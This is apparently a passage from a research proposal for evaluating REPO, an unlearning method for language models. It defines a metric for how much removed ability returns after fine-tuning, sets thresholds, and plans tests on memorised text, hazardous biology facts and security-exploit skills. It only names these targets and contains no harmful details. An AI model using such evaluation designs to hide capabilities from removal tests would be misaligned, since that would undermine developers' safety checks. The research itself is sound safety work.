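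| Hazardous knowledge | Hazardous and harmless passages on the same topics | Accuracy on held-out facts, without easily guessed questions | Introductory virology and general biology |
| Unsafe skills | Successful and failed attempts at security tasks on a sealed test system | Share of new tasks completed in a fixed number of attempts | Repairing the same flaws, and ordinary programming |

REPO puts no direct pressure on the first token after a shared prompt, so the discriminator for memorised text and facts has to compare the states just before an answer the model has learned with the states just before an answer that was not in its training data. The anchor should also leave out the memorised openings.

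Testing REPO on a second dataset of harmless facts, such as Deeb and Roger's event dates, would help to interpret a failure on hazardous knowledge. Sentences about real and invented events can share a structure, so the discriminator would have few differences of topic or style to use. If REPO removed the dates but not the biology, the problem would probably be the biology pairs.

The held-out test suits memorised text well, because learning to recite one article doesn't help a model recite another. Deeb and Roger say that their test can't cover skills such as coding, since practice on one task legitimately improves performance on others. When Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on Python coding, they gave the original model the same fine-tuning as the unlearned ones and compared the results. The skill experiment should do this too, and should add an older model that is about as good at ordinary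 programming but rarely completes the security tasks. The older model's progress would show roughly how much of the improvement is new learning.

For every target, the main result would be the share of the ability that survives after fine-tuning:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

Each $A$ is a score after the same fine-tuning, and $A_{\text{never}}$ is the score of a model without the ability. Substitutes for $A_{\text{never}}$ can be guessing accuracy for held-out facts and the extraction rate of unseen passages for memorised text. A value of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than a model without the ability, and 1 means that unlearning had no lasting effect.

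A value of $S$ below 0.25 would be a reasonable pass, and a value above 0.5 would be a failure. These limits are a matter of judgement, but they match the existing results quite well. The combination left shares that were all below 25%, while RMU left shares that were all above 60%. The test sets have to be large enough to distinguish a pass from a failure. A score from 157 questions has a margin of error of up to 8 points, or about 0.2 in $S$ when the original model is 39 points above guessing. Rotating the groups so that all 785 facts serve as test questions would cut the margin in $S$ to about 0.09.

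| Target | Fine-tuning before the final test | Result for generalisation | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Separate toxic text, for 30, 1,570 and 10,000 updates | None: this is a check that REPO still beats NPO and RMU in a modern model | None: failure here would point to the model's size or training |
| Memorised text | Half of the forgotten passages, for up to 1,570 updates | $S$ below 0.25 on the other half | $S$ above 0.5, or no better than NPO |
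| Hazardous knowledge | Four fifths of the facts, for up to 1,570 updates | $S$ below 0.25 on the remaining facts | $S$ above 0.5, or no better than RMU |
| Unsafe skills | Security tasks with other kinds of flaw, for up to 1,570 updates | $S$ below 0.25, with repair and programming intact | $S$ above 0.5, or an equal loss of repair skills |

To pass, a model should also lose no more than 5% of its score on the neighbouring ability, the limit Deeb and Roger used for retained material. The general claim about REPO would require passes on all three new targets. Passes on memorised text and facts but not on skills would support a narrower claim, which could still be useful to developers.

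For hazardous knowledge, REPO can also be compared with data filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models. REPO could unlearn biology from the unfiltered model. The same 10,000 updates on biology documents would then show whether the unlearned model relearns faster than the filtered one. These models are weaker than Qwen3.5-9B, but no other removal target has such a closely matched reference model.

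New probes, trained at every layer before and after unlearning on examples that REPO's discriminator did not use, would help explain a failure. If the probes can't separate the pairs even before unlearning, the data are unsuitable and the run provides little evidence about REPO. If they can still separate them afterwards, the discriminator was too weak or in the wrong place. The most damaging result for the general claim would be that the probes fail at every layer while the model still recites the passage or completes the tasks, which would confirm the telephone example in a real model.

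To test whether a better discriminator would help, the experiment should place it at the final block, at a middle block, and at several blocks from the bottom to the top. Each placement should be tried with a single-layer discriminator, REPO's two-layer version, and a much larger one. If $S$ falls as the discriminator covers more layers or grows in capacity, REPO's design was the limitation. If $S$ stays high in all nine combinations while the fresh probes fail, a stronger discriminator is unlikely to help. A tenth version could give the discriminator the next token as well as the hidden state, which is the change most likely to matter for memorised text.
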